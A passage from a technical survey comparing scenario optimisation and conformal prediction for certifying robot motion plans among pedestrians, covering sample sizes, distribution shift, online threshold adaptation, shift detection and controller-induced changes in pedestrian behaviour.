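One of the two quadcopter failures with ellipsoids was a numerical problem that did not cause a collision. Ten runs are too few to separate the planners in the car test, where ten successes out of ten only support a failure rate below 26% with 95% confidence. The quadcopter result is stronger, though a difference this large in favour of the ellipsoids would occur by chance about 8% of the time if the two planners were equally good. In the quadcopter test, the learned covariance was also blended with a fixed one to make the planner less cautious.

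In the familiar region, the one-step errors stayed inside the ellipsoids more than 99.33% of the time, as intended. In another test, the car started outside the training region, and its first errors fell outside the ellipsoids. Later errors fell back inside as the planner collected new data, and did so sooner with 2,250 calibration points than with 4,250. With nearly equal weights, the threshold is roughly the 15th largest score in the smaller set and the 28th largest in the larger one, so it takes fewer new errors to raise the threshold in the smaller set. A robot that enters unfamiliar territory is therefore least protected at the start, before it has recorded errors there.

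The planner can also avoid states far from the calibration data. When Srinivasan and colleagues added a penalty for such states, the car took a longer route around an unseen area, and its average prediction error fell by 88%.

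## Comparing the scenario and conformal guarantees

In the test by Vlahakis and colleagues, conformal calibration needs far fewer noise sequences than the scenario program, although the same theory covers both methods. They differ in how many quantities the designer fits to the data used to certify the result.

### A conformal threshold as a scenario program

Suppose a designer has N nonconformity scores and wants the smallest threshold C that covers all of them except the r largest:

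minimise C subject to Rᵢ ≤ C for the N − r smallest scores.

This is a scenario program with one variable and r discarded scenarios. O'Sullivan and colleagues show that if no two scores are equal, it meets the conditions under which the batch bound on discarded scenarios is exact. One score supports the solution at every stage, and each discarded score lies above every later solution. With d = 1, the violation probability V = P(R > C) therefore satisfies

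P( V > ε ) = Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to r.

This is a Beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and N − r, and its mean is (r + 1)/(N + 1). To keep the mean at or below ε, the designer can discard at most ⌊ε(N + 1)⌋ − 1 scores, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The largest score that remains then has rank

N − r = N + 1 − ⌊ε(N + 1)⌋ = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉,

which is the conformal rank. With 100 scores and ε = 5%, the designer discards four and uses the 96th smallest.

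The binomial sum also gives the data-conditional guarantee. The designer discards as many scores as possible while keeping the sum at or below β, which is Vovk's exact condition. For 1,000 scores, ε = 10% and β = 10⁻⁶, the designer can discard 57 scores, which gives rank 943, as before. O'Sullivan and colleagues also give an explicit rule, N ≥ (2/ε)(r + ln(1/β)), but it requires more scores than necessary for a single threshold. With no discards, ε = 5% and β = 10⁻⁶, the rule requires 553 scores, although 270 are enough.

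### A scenario program as conformal prediction

The link also works in the other direction. Take a convex scenario program with d variables, whose solution x\* must satisfy g(x, ξ) ≤ 0 for each of N recorded walks ξ. O'Sullivan and colleagues apply the original form of conformal prediction, which refits the model with the new data point included. Refitting here means solving the program again with N + 1 walks. Each walk's score is the value of g at the new solution, so it is zero if the walk's constraint is active and negative otherwise.

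Suppose the program is fully supported, with exactly d active constraints. If the old plan x\* is safe for the new walk, adding that walk leaves the solution unchanged, and the new walk scores below the d support scenarios. If x\* fails for the new walk, the walk becomes a support scenario, and its score is among the d highest. The plan therefore fails exactly when the new walk ranks in the top d of N + 1. Conformal validity limits the probability of this to d/(N + 1), the known bound on a scenario program's average violation.

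The proof applies slightly more generally than its stated assumptions. O'Sullivan and colleagues assume that no scores are tied, although all d support scenarios score zero. The guarantee still holds, because ties can only increase conformal coverage. They also leave programs with fewer than d support scenarios to future work. For those programs, the conformal set may not exactly match the set of safe walks, but the bound still holds if at most d constraints are active, because a walk that makes the old plan unsafe still ranks in the top d.

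### Recordings needed for one planning task

Consider a 20-step mission for a robot with two inputs per step, so that a plan has 40 variables. The planning problem is convex if the robot only has to stay behind the pedestrian. For a 5% tolerance, the designer needs the following numbers of recordings:

| What the designer fits to the recordings | Quantities fitted | N for an average violation of 5% | N for β = 10⁻⁶ |
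|---|---|---|---|
| One conformal threshold | 1 | 19 | 270 |
| A separate radius for each step | 20 | 399 | 962 |
| The whole plan | 40 | 799 | about 1,530, or 2,153 by the explicit rule |

The conformal figures assume a threshold equal to the largest score. In the middle row, each radius equals the largest error at that step. By Boole's inequality, Lindemann and colleagues' separate thresholds also require 399 recordings, so dividing ε among 20 steps takes as much data as fitting 20 parameters.

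The gap widens for longer missions. A 100-step plan has 200 variables, so it needs 3,999 recordings for the average bound, or 8,553 under the explicit rule with β = 10⁻⁶. A single threshold still needs 19 or 270, respectively, provided each recording covers all 100 steps.

These figures exclude the recordings used to train the predictor and set the weights in the score. A scenario program built from whole recorded walks needs no predictor, so the practical saving in recordings may be smaller than the table suggests.

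### What the saving costs

The designer fixes the conformal region before the planner chooses a path, so the region has to allow for errors in every direction and at every step. The plan must avoid the whole region, including parts that are barely relevant to the chosen path.

An example shows how much clearance this can cost. Suppose the forecast errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.2 m in each direction and are independent between steps. The robot comes close to the pedestrian only at step 10, when it has to stay behind. Both methods use the same stored forecast errors, with ε = 5% and β = 10⁻⁶. The conformal score is the largest error over the 20 steps, and the scenario program optimises all 40 inputs without discarding any recordings. The typical extra clearance at step 10 is then:

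| Recordings | Conformal region | Scenario program |
|---|---|---|
| 270 | 0.85 m | no 5% certificate |
| 643 | 0.76 m | 0.61 m, certified by counting support scenarios |
| 2,153 | 0.72 m | 0.68 m, certified in advance |

If the designer knew the error distribution, a clearance of 0.33 m would be enough. The conformal plan is so cautious because a large error at any step, in any direction, counts towards its 5%. Only errors towards the robot at step 10 affect the scenario plan, but it has to allow for the largest one recorded, so its clearance grows as recordings are added, while the conformal clearance shrinks. To bring the scenario plan closer to 0.33 m, the designer has to discard recordings, which requires collecting more of them first.

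The certificate for 643 recordings depends on the plan having a single support scenario, which the designer learns only after solving for the plan. If the robot stayed close to the pedestrian throughout the mission, more recordings would be support scenarios and the bound would be weaker.

A conformal region requires extra clearance, but its guarantee covers every plan that avoids the region. The designer can therefore compare cost functions without the loss of confidence that repeated scenario programs bring, and the robot can replan without new data.

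### Non-convex planning

If the robot may pass the pedestrian on either side, the planning problem is not convex. The conformal certificate still holds, because the designer computes the region before planning. The scenario program, however, may now have more than d support scenarios, so the designer can certify a plan only after solving, by searching for a small set of scenarios that gives the same plan.

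A third option is to apply conformal prediction to the finished plan instead of the forecast. *Conformal Predictive Programming for Chance Constrained Optimization* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) computes a plan that satisfies the constraint on the required share of one data set. Because the optimiser has already used these data, the method then evaluates the constraint function f on a second data set and takes the conformal threshold of its values. If the threshold is zero or negative, the plan meets the tolerance. Otherwise, the designer can count how often the plan satisfies the constraint on the second data set and certify the risk that this count supports.

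This avoids the oversized region and works for any number of variables, but each certificate covers only one plan, so a robot that replans would need fresh calibration data for every new plan.

Zhao and colleagues tested three ways of solving the program on a convex problem with a 10% target, using 200 samples for planning and 200 for calibration. The certified risks were 11%, 12% and 13%, at 90% confidence. These figures are higher than necessary because they use the simpler formula based on Hoeffding's inequality. The 12% figure corresponds to eight failures in 200 samples, for which the exact binomial bound is about 6.4%.

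They also compare computing times on a non-convex problem with one variable. Solving the scenario program took 0.06 seconds, but certifying the solution took another 10.3 seconds because it required a search for a small set of scenarios that determines the solution. Their method took between 0.2 and 6.2 seconds to find a solution, depending on the formulation, and then only had to count successes. This comparison overstates how hard it is to certify the scenario solution for this problem. The constraint is always tightest for the largest sample, so a designer can see without a search that at most one scenario determines the solution, although this shortcut isn't available for a robot in a crowd.

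### Assumptions side by side

Scenario theorems assume independent draws, while the basic conformal guarantee requires only exchangeable data. They differ mainly because designers usually want the scenario guarantee in its data-conditional form, and data-conditional guarantees require independence under either method.

| | Scenario program | Conformal region |
|---|---|---|
| Data for a marginal guarantee | Exchangeable, though the theorems are usually stated for independent draws | Exchangeable |
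| Data for a data-conditional guarantee | Independent draws from one distribution | Independent draws from one distribution |
| Predictor | Optional; its training data must be separate from the scenarios | Required; its training data must be separate from the calibration set |
| Planning problem | Convex for a sample size fixed in advance; otherwise the designer counts scenarios after solving | Any |
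| Solution | Feasible, and unique or chosen by a fixed rule | Any plan that avoids the region, if one exists |
| Ties and degeneracy | Can invalidate a count of support scenarios | Can only increase coverage |
| What drives the sample size | Number of variables or support scenarios | Number of parameters fitted to the calibration set, usually one |
| What the certificate covers | The computed plan | Every plan that avoids the region |
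| Effect of the robot on pedestrians | None, unless the scenarios already include it | None, unless the calibration data already include it |

### Neural reachable tubes

When both methods certify the same fixed object, they give the same bound. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) demonstrates this for a network that estimates which states are safe. A reachable tube is the set of states from which a system will eventually collide, however well it is controlled. For three simulated cars, the state has nine dimensions, too many to compute the tube on a grid. Lin and Bansal therefore train a network to approximate the tube, sample N states that the network classifies as safe, and simulate each one. If k of them end in a collision, both methods bound the unsafe share of the states classified as safe by the ε at which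 the binomial probability of at most k collisions in N samples equals β.

In one test, 731 of 3,684,118 sampled states led to a collision, so with 90% confidence at least 99.979% of the set is safe. Because the sample is large, raising the confidence to 1 − β with β = 10⁻¹⁶ lowers this bound only to about 99.97%.

Lin and Bansal's earlier method could certify only sets with no observed collisions. Allowing some collisions increased the certified volume from 0.56 to 0.81, while the guaranteed safe share fell from 99.999% to 99.974%. They then retrained the network on simulated outcomes and required 99.99% safety. The certified volume rose from 0.782 to 0.80 for the cars and from 0.334 to 0.366 for a rocket landing. For a rocket that also had to avoid no-go zones, it rose from zero to 0.19.

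O'Sullivan and colleagues object that the scenario theorem behind this bound requires the designer to fix the number of discarded samples in advance, whereas Lin and Bansal count the collisions afterwards. The objection applies to the proof, but the bound still holds for a set chosen before sampling, because the number of collisions is then binomial and the formula is the standard Clopper–Pearson confidence limit for an unknown proportion. If the designer compares M candidate sets on the same samples, the chance of error rises to at most Mβ, which for a million sets is still negligible at β = 10⁻¹⁶.

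### Fitting the shape of the region

Zono-conformal prediction fits a region's shape as well as its size to the calibration data, so it lies between fitting a single threshold and optimising a full plan. Lützow and colleagues compare it with conformal intervals calibrated separately for each output of a network. The table gives the smallest miss rate that each method can certify with 90% confidence.

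| Data set (outputs, calibration points) | Intervals, no discards | Zonotopes, no discards | Intervals, 5 discards per output | Zonotopes, 5 discards in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy (2; 77) | 5.0% | 25.1% | 26.2% | 49.3% |
| Photovoltaic (4; 864) | 0.8% | 5.8% | 5.4% | 10.4% |
| RF1 (8; 900) | 1.3% | 3.0% | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| Five other tasks (2; 1,000) | 0.4% | 2.0% | 2.2% | 4.5% |

Without discards, the zonotopes' certificates are between two and eight times weaker. The difference is largest for the Energy data, where the method fits 15 parameters to 77 points and coverage on test data was also particularly low. In most tasks, however, the zonotopes were smaller than the intervals and had similar coverage on test data. The reduction in size was largest when the outputs were strongly correlated, as in forecasts of solar power for four successive hours, and small when the fitted zonotopes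 were almost box-shaped.

For RF1 with discards, the zonotopes have the stronger certificate because of the choice of baseline. Separate intervals for eight outputs involve eight thresholds and up to 40 discarded points, whereas one conformal score for all the outputs, such as the largest error, would need one threshold and five discards and could certify a miss rate of about 1.0%.

The method in *Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction* is also based on scenario theory and comes in two versions. One version discards scenarios and includes split conformal prediction as a special case. The other penalises violations, which also works for non-convex problems but takes more computation. In the experiments, coverage or region size varied less between calibration runs than with methods that split the data.

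*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) uses a linear program to find how much uncertainty a model of a dynamical system needs to reproduce recorded behaviour. In tests on two simulated systems and an industrial robot, the resulting models covered unseen behaviour more reliably than split conformal calibration did, with sets of similar or smaller size.

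They also point out that a separate set for each time step can allow sequences that the system cannot produce. In their example, a pendulum at rest receives a single push of size a in one direction or the other, so its first two measured angles are either both a or both −a. The set for each step contains both values, so together the sets also allow a followed by −a. This does not affect a fixed plan that only has to avoid collisions, because the robot must clear every possible position at each step anyway. For a task that links several steps, such as keeping two temperatures close for an hour, the planner may have to guard against sequences that never occur.

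## Deployment environments that differ from the calibration data

Scenario and conformal guarantees both assume that the pedestrians the robot meets come from the same population as those in the data. Snow, a festival or a move to another city can break that assumption, whatever the controller does. Even a careful attempt to reproduce the original conditions may fail. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which researchers rebuilt the test sets of two image-recognition benchmarks using the original procedures. Accuracy fell below the published figures by 3–15% on one benchmark and by more than 11% on the other. Cauchois and colleagues also changed the mix of inputs in nine regression data sets. The 95% conformal intervals often contained the true value less than 95% of the time, sometimes much less, even when the change was small.

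If the designer knows how much more or less often each situation occurs in the new environment than in the calibration data, weighted calibration can correct for the difference, as with learned dynamics. Without that knowledge, the designer can enlarge the threshold in advance, adjust it as errors are observed, or detect the shift and switch to a more cautious controller.

### Enlarging the threshold in advance

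Suppose the new distribution of scores lies within a total variation distance r of the old one. The probability that a score exceeds the threshold can then rise by at most r, so the designer can calibrate at ε − r instead of ε. For ε = 0.05 and r = 0.03, the designer calibrates at 0.02, and the rank formula requires at least 49 trajectories for a finite threshold.

The table shows the penalty for this at a single forecast step. The Gaussian errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 m in each direction. The heavy-tailed errors have the same 95% radius, but the probability of an error larger than x falls as 1/x².

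| Assumed shift r | Calibrate at | Trajectories needed | Radius, Gaussian errors | Radius, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 19 | 0.49 m | 0.49 m |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 24 | 0.51 m | 0.55 m |
| 0.03 | 0.02 | 49 | 0.56 m | 0.77 m |
| 0.04 | 0.01 | 99 | 0.61 m | 1.09 m |
| 0.049 | 0.001 | 999 | 0.74 m | 3.46 m |
| 0.05 | 0 | no number is enough | infinite | infinite |

At r = 0.05, one new pedestrian in twenty may do something that no recorded pedestrian did, and the prediction error for that pedestrian may be arbitrarily large. No finite threshold can then guarantee 95% coverage, however many recordings the designer has.

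Cauchois and colleagues use a different kind of distance, an f-divergence, to limit the shifts they guard against. An f-divergence measures how far the ratio of the new probabilities to the old ones is from 1. They prove that the worst-case threshold within a given limit is an ordinary quantile of the old scores at a stricter level. That level depends on the divergence and its limit but not on the distribution of the scores, so a one-dimensional search finds it.

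Their version of the chi-squared divergence is half the average squared deviation of that ratio from 1, taken over the old distribution. If it is at most ρ, a miss rate of u under the old distribution can rise to at most

u + √( 2ρu(1 − u) ).

A chi-squared bound suits changes in the proportions of familiar behaviour, while a total variation bound suits a small amount of new behaviour. If only the share of pedestrians who run changes, from 10% to 23%, the total variation distance can be 0.13, which leaves no finite threshold for a 5% target. The chi-squared divergence is only 0.094. With a chi-squared bound of ρ = 0.1, the designer calibrates at 0.86%, for which 115 trajectories are enough. But if 3% of pedestrians in the new environment behave in a way that had zero probability in the old distribution, the chi-squared divergence is infinite, whereas a total variation bound of 0.03 still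 works.

Neither works well when every error increases slightly, for example when fog adds up to 10 cm to each one. In that case, the designer can add 10 cm to the threshold. *When Environments Shift* describes a rule that both adds such a margin and calibrates at a stricter level, much as robust scenario programs do.

### Who supplies the distance

The designer has to choose the assumed shift r, and recordings from the old environment contain no information about it. If r is too low, the guarantee weakens gradually. For example, a threshold calibrated to a miss rate of 0.02 for an assumed shift of 0.03 still limits the miss rate to 0.08 if the true shift is 0.06.

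Recordings from the new environment can help, but the designer would usually do better to use them to recalibrate. Under a standard bound on empirical distributions, estimating the miss rate at every possible threshold to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, requires about 18,400 new walks. Setting a new 5% threshold requires only 19 walks for a marginal guarantee, or 59 for a data-conditional guarantee with 95% confidence.

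A stated distance between the calibration and deployment distributions is most useful before any new data exist, when the designer has to judge how much conditions will change. The designer might base that judgement on how much the scores changed between earlier sites or seasons. Cauchois and colleagues also develop estimators of plausible shifts, but they describe this part of their method as "still heuristic".

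Only the distance between the score distributions matters. It is never larger than the distance between the distributions of whole walks, and it can be much smaller. If people in a new city keep left instead of right, their walks look very different, but the predictor may be just as accurate.

### Synthetic errors for the observed conditions

A designer can also reduce the shift that the threshold has to allow for. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman and colleagues assume that a quantity the robot can observe, such as traffic density or visibility, indicates which distribution it faces. They train a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into realistic samples, to generate forecast errors for any value of that quantity. During a mission, the robot measures the quantity, generates synthetic errors for the measured value and computes a conformal threshold from them. It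 then adds a margin for the difference between synthetic and real errors.

Rahaman and colleagues tested their approach in the ORCA simulator, where a vehicle has to pass two other agents in a two-lane corridor. Ten test environments shift the agents' goals sideways by increasing amounts and make the agents slightly faster than in the original calibration data. They trained the diffusion model on every second environment and held out the other five. The vehicle identifies its environment from the agents' average sideways speed over a short initial period.

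With a 90% target, the original fixed calibration led to frequent safety violations when the vehicle planned only once. Synthetic errors without a margin also led to violations. With the margin, the planner reached its coverage target in all ten environments and was almost always safe. Replanning prevented many collisions even where coverage was poor, so collision counts under replanning are a weak test of the thresholds.

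The experiment supports the method for conditions close to those in the training data. Four of the five unseen environments fall between two training environments, and the sideways speed is almost enough to identify the environment. The method would not detect a festival that changed how people walk without changing the measured quantity.

The margin also depends on a distance that, as Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge, cannot be determined without prior knowledge. They estimate it from a few trajectories in the new environment or, if there are none, from the nearest known conditions. Using the nearest conditions assumes that behaviour changes smoothly from one condition to the next.

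They also compute a margin from the diffusion model's error, but their guarantee does not cover it. The theory behind this margin bounds the 2-Wasserstein distance, a root-mean-square displacement between synthetic and real errors. Adding the margin to the threshold is valid only if no error is displaced by more than the margin. If 1% of real errors are 1 m larger than their synthetic counterparts and the rest are identical, the root-mean-square displacement is only 0.1 m. For the 90% target, a valid rule would be to calibrate at a 6% miss rate and add five times the computed margin, because at most 1/25 (4%) of the errors can be displaced by more than five times the root-mean-square value.

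Generating the errors also takes time. Planning alone took about 42 ms per step. With 500 to 1,000 synthetic samples, the total stayed under 500 ms, but each simulation step covers only 125 ms, so a real vehicle may need a faster generator.

### Adjusting the threshold online

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, needs neither a distance nor a model of the shift. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, give the rule in a form that adjusts the threshold directly:

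Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ + η(mₜ − ε).

Here mₜ is 1 if the error at step t exceeded the threshold Cₜ (a miss) and 0 otherwise (a hit), and η is a step size. With ε = 0.05 and η = 5 cm, each miss raises the threshold by 4.75 cm and each hit lowers it by 0.25 cm, so nineteen hits cancel one miss.

Adding up n updates shows why the miss rate approaches ε:

(m₁ + … + mₙ)/n − ε = (Cₙ₊₁ − C₁)/(ηn).

If errors always lie between 0 and B and the threshold starts in that range, it never leaves the range by more than η. The miss rate over n steps is therefore within (B + η)/(ηn) of ε for every sequence of errors, even one that an adversary chooses. For B = 2 m and η = 5 cm, the bound is 41/n. This is greater than 1 for a 20-step mission, so it guarantees nothing there, and it takes 4,100 steps to guarantee a miss rate within one percentage point of ε.

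*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to predictive control. The planner needs prediction regions for several steps ahead, but the robot can check a five-step forecast only five steps after making it. The algorithm therefore updates the regions from delayed observations, and the planner avoids the current ones. Regions for longer forecasts respond later to a shift.

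Shin, Ra and Yang (2026) address the computing time of online calibration in crowded spaces with a functional conformal planner, FCP-MPC. It calibrates an envelope for a whole field instead of treating each obstacle separately, so its computing time hardly depends on the number of obstacles. They tested it on recordings of pedestrians and on a simulated quadrotor among up to 280 moving obstacles. It reached goals where other conformal planners became too cautious or too slow. Under a distribution shift, however, it too guarantees coverage only in the long run.

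### Misses that come together

A long-run miss rate of 5% still allows the misses to come all at once. Suppose the threshold has settled at 0.3 m when fog arrives and every forecast error becomes 0.8 m. With η = 5 cm, the robot's region becomes large enough only after eleven misses in a row. The miss rate over the first 1,000 steps in fog is about 6%, close to the target, but the pedestrian is outside the region for more than half of the first 20-step mission. When the fog clears and the errors shrink again, the threshold takes 200 steps to return to 0.3 m, during which the robot is too cautious.

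A larger step size speeds up both changes but makes the threshold less steady. With η = 50 cm, two misses raise the threshold enough to cover the new errors, but every later miss raises it by almost half a metre.

The rule also responds only after a miss. If a pedestrian was outside the region and the robot hit them, the larger threshold protects only the next pedestrian. Nineteen correct predictions would restore the average without undoing the collision. For collisions, this guarantee therefore has the same weakness as the time-averaged scenario bound.

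An operator could instead update once per mission, using the largest weighted error over the whole walk as the score. The long-run guarantee would then limit the share of missions with any miss, which is closer to what the operator wants. But with scores in the same range, getting within one percentage point of the target would take 4,100 missions, and the failures could still cluster after a shift.

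Liang and colleagues point out that a method can achieve exactly the right long-run coverage without producing useful regions, by returning either an empty region or an infinite one at each step. At 95% coverage, a robot using such regions would stand still 95% of the time, when the region is infinite, and ignore pedestrians the other 5%, when it is empty.

They propose a stricter measure, the training-conditional regret. It is the sum, over all steps, of the expected absolute difference between the target coverage and the actual coverage given all past data. Because the differences are absolute, regions that are too large can no longer compensate for regions that are too small. The regret of the all-or-nothing method, for example, grows in proportion to the number of steps.

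Their own method recalibrates on recent data and starts over when it detects a change. If the distribution changes K times in n steps, its regret grows at most like √((K + 1)n), up to logarithmic factors. With nine changes in 10,000 steps, the bound gives an average coverage error of about three percentage points per step, ignoring constants and logarithms. They also prove that no method that sets its threshold from past scores can achieve a better rate in the worst case, so some loss of coverage after an unannounced change is unavoidable.

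The result is less reassuring for a single mission. It assumes independent data, but successive positions of one pedestrian are dependent. The constants are also so large that, with the detection limit used in the proof, an alarm about 1,000 steps into the data would require more than 5,000 consecutive misses. The method would probably adapt sooner because it also recalculates its threshold between alarms, but the theorem is about very long streams of data.

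### Switching to a worst-case controller

A robot can also check for signs of a shift before its forecasts fail. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager, 2025) presents a controller, SODA-MPC, that does this for a car approaching a pedestrian. It forecasts the pedestrian's position with ten small neural networks trained on the same data. The forecasts tend to differ more when the pedestrian's behaviour is unfamiliar, so the controller uses their spread as a warning signal. In normal operation, it keeps the car away from the average forecast position.

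Contreras and colleagues set the warning level by conformal calibration. They take one data point from each of 100 recorded walks, rank the 100 spreads and use the 97th smallest as the level. By the rank argument, the spread of a new point from the same distribution exceeds this level with probability 4/101, or about 4%.

After an alarm, the car stops using the forecasts and avoids every position the pedestrian could reach at a top speed of 4.5 m/s. This is safe whatever the pedestrian does, provided they don't exceed that speed and a plan exists. A pedestrian in the middle of the 7.2 m wide simulated road could reach either edge in 0.8 seconds, so the car often has to stop.

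The controller was tested on ten recorded crossings and ten altered ones, in which the pedestrian starts normally but after 1.3 seconds runs straight at the car.

| Controller | Ordinary crossings in which the car passed the pedestrian | Collisions when the pedestrian attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast only | 70% | yes |
| Conformal regions of Lindemann and colleagues | 60% | yes |
| SODA-MPC | 60% | none |
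| Reachable positions only | consistently failed to reach its goal | none |

SODA-MPC was the only one of these controllers to make progress in ordinary traffic and avoid a collision in all ten attacks. With only ten attacks, its collision rate under attack could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

The detector raised false alarms at 12 of 270 ordinary checks (4.4%), close to the calibrated 4%. Each crossing has 27 checks, so if false alarms were independent across checks, about two-thirds of ordinary crossings would include at least one. After a false alarm, the car can return to normal operation when the spread falls again.

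The same effect appeared when Contreras and colleagues tested Trajectron++, a larger predictor, on recorded city traffic. They flagged a trajectory if any step exceeded a limit calibrated to a 4% false-alarm rate per step, which wrongly flagged 13.9% of 6,230 ordinary trajectories. Calibrating on the largest signal in each trajectory would control the false-alarm rate for whole trajectories.

The calibration in the main test also has a weakness, because the calibration points came from the same 100 walks as the training points. The ensemble had therefore already seen most of each calibration pedestrian's path. Its members may disagree more about a new pedestrian, which would push the false-alarm rate above 4%. The measured rate was 4.4%, which suggests the effect was small here.

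### Why false alarms are easier to bound than missed shifts

Calibration on ordinary walks shows how large the warning signal gets when nothing has changed, but not how large it gets after a shift. Contreras and colleagues state that their guarantee for SODA-MPC's detector covers only false alarms. An alarm that went off at random at 4% of checks would have the same guarantee and would miss 96% of shifted behaviour. Networks trained on the same data can also agree on a wrong forecast, which keeps the spread between their forecasts small.

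In the attack simulations, the detector recognised the new behaviour at 210 of 230 checks (91.3%). All 20 misses came at the first two checks after the pedestrian changed course. The checks are 0.2 seconds apart, so the car drove on for at least 0.4 seconds with a wrong forecast, which is about 4 m at its initial speed of 10 m/s. The fallback works only if the car can still stop or swerve after that delay. The detection rate also applies only to one extreme kind of attack. A pedestrian who hesitates more often than the recorded ones may not trigger the alarm.

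Small shifts are hard to detect by judging one walk at a time. If a detector raises a false alarm on 4% of walks from the calibration environment, and the total variation distance between the distributions of walks in the calibration and new environments is 0.03, it can flag at most 7% of walks in the new environment. But the same shift can raise a fixed controller's collision rate from 5% to 8%.

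Detecting such a shift takes evidence from many missions. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, collect it by betting against the claim that the risk is still at most ε. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and after each mission multiplies it by

1 + λ(z − ε),

where z is 1 if the mission failed and 0 otherwise, and the monitor chooses the stake λ from past data. If the risk never exceeds ε, the wealth has no tendency to grow, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. An alarm at a wealth of 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of being false over the whole life of the robot, however long that is.

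The monitor detects larger shifts sooner. With ε = 0.05 and the best possible stakes from the moment of the shift, it takes about 33 missions, including six or seven failures, to detect an increase in the failure rate to 20%. An increase to 8% takes about 570 missions and 46 failures. Real delays are longer because the monitor has to learn its stakes. Timans and colleagues also find that a shift takes longer to detect when it follows a long period of good performance. In their tests on image data and records from a ship's turbine, the betting monitors kept false alarms within the limit but responded later than a simple running average, which exceeded the limit.

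Their false-alarm guarantee does not cover missed violations. They prove that the monitor eventually detects a lasting violation, but they give no fixed deadline that holds for every shift.

For a delivery robot, z should record whether the pedestrian left the conformal region, since most such misses are harmless and the operator can learn from them before anyone is hurt. The threshold should then come from a data-conditional calibration. With a marginal threshold, nearly half of all calibration sets give a true miss rate slightly above 5%, and in those cases the monitor would eventually raise an alarm even if the pedestrians had not changed.

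## Controllers that change the behaviour they were calibrated on

A robot can change how pedestrians behave when it changes its own behaviour. Suppose a designer records pedestrians around a robot that passes close to them, calibrates a region on the forecast errors, and makes the robot avoid that region. The robot now takes a wider path or waits. Pedestrians who used to step aside now walk straight on, and others hurry past in front of it, so the forecast errors change. New recordings would give a different region, which would change the robot's path again.

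When a controller changes the behaviour it was calibrated on, Binny and Dixit call the change an endogenous distribution shift. Perdomo and co-workers described the general problem in 2020 as performative prediction, in which a forecast influences the outcome it predicts. Lindemann and colleagues assume no such shift in their conformal planner.

People's reactions to the robot do not invalidate the guarantee if the robot runs the same controller during recording and afterwards. The recordings then already contain reactions to that controller, and old and new missions are exchangeable. The guarantee fails when the controller changes, and adding a conformal region to the planner changes the controller.

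Let Q(C) be the 95% quantile of the forecast error when the planner avoids a region of radius C. A designer who calibrates on data recorded without a region gets the threshold Q(0), but once the robot uses this threshold, the quantile becomes Q(Q(0)). Suppose Q(C) = 0.3 + 0.5C, perhaps because a hesitant robot makes people hesitate too. The first calibration then gives a radius of 0.3 m, but using it raises the quantile to 0.45 m. For Gaussian errors, the region then misses 26% of pedestrians instead of 5%. A radius of 0.6 m would be self-consistent, because Q(0.6) = 0.6. If people instead walk more predictably around a careful robot, Q falls as C grows, and the first region is too large.

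### Scenarios that ignore the plan

Scenario programs have the same weakness if the scenarios don't depend on the plan. Suppose the robot that follows a pedestrian comes within a metre, and one person in ten stops to let it pass. Recordings made without a robot close behind contain no such stops. A program with 643 of these recordings can therefore certify a 5% risk for a plan that fails in 10% of missions, and more recordings of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

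Scenario theory can handle reactions if the designer has a model of them. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, describe a pedestrian's next position as a function of their current position, the robot's state and input, and a random term ν for the pedestrian's intentions. The whole walk is then Y(x, ν), and the constraint becomes

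f(x, Y(x, ν)) ≤ 0.

This is an ordinary scenario constraint with ν as the uncertain quantity. The distribution of ν does not depend on the plan x, so the theorem's assumption of one fixed distribution holds again. However, the constraint is rarely convex, even for the robot that only follows, so the designer has to count scenarios after solving. The certificate also depends on the reaction model being right. A recording cannot replace the model, because it shows only how a person reacted to the plan that was carried out.

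Testing the finished plan still works if each test is a new mission in which the robot carries out that plan. As before, 270 missions without a failure certify a 5% limit on the failure probability with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶, and the result now accounts for people's reactions to the robot. But the robot has to carry out the plan among real people before it is certified, and every new plan needs another 270 missions.

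### Recalibrating until nothing changes

Binny and Dixit run the robot, record its missions, recompute the conformal thresholds, and repeat until the thresholds hardly change. They describe each round as a map from one distribution of missions to the next. Conformal calibration turns a distribution D into thresholds q = CP(D), and running the planner with these thresholds produces a new distribution F(q). At a fixed point, D = F(CP(D)), so the robot faces the distribution it was calibrated on and the conformal guarantee applies.

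The convergence theorem uses two constants. L_CP bounds how much the thresholds can change when the distribution moves by one unit of Wasserstein distance, and L_MPC bounds how far the distribution can move when the thresholds change by one unit. If the product of the two is below 1, each round shrinks the distance between any two starting distributions by at least that factor. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, the process then converges to a unique fixed point from any starting distribution.

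Binny and Dixit argue that L_CP is at most 1 under mild conditions. This is true if every walk changes only slightly, but Wasserstein distance is an average, so it can be small even when a few walks change a lot. For example, suppose 95% of errors are 0.3 m and the rest are 1.3 m, so the 95% quantile is 0.3 m. If 0.1% of pedestrians now stray a metre further, the Wasserstein distance is 0.001 m but the quantile rises by 1 m, so L_CP would have to be at least 1,000.

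A more direct condition is that the process converges near a fixed point if the slope of Q there is between −1 and 1. With Q(C) = 1.1 − 1.2C, the slope is −1.2 and the fixed point is 0.5 m. A start at 0.6 m leads to 0.38 m, then 0.64 m, then 0.33 m, and the swings keep growing.

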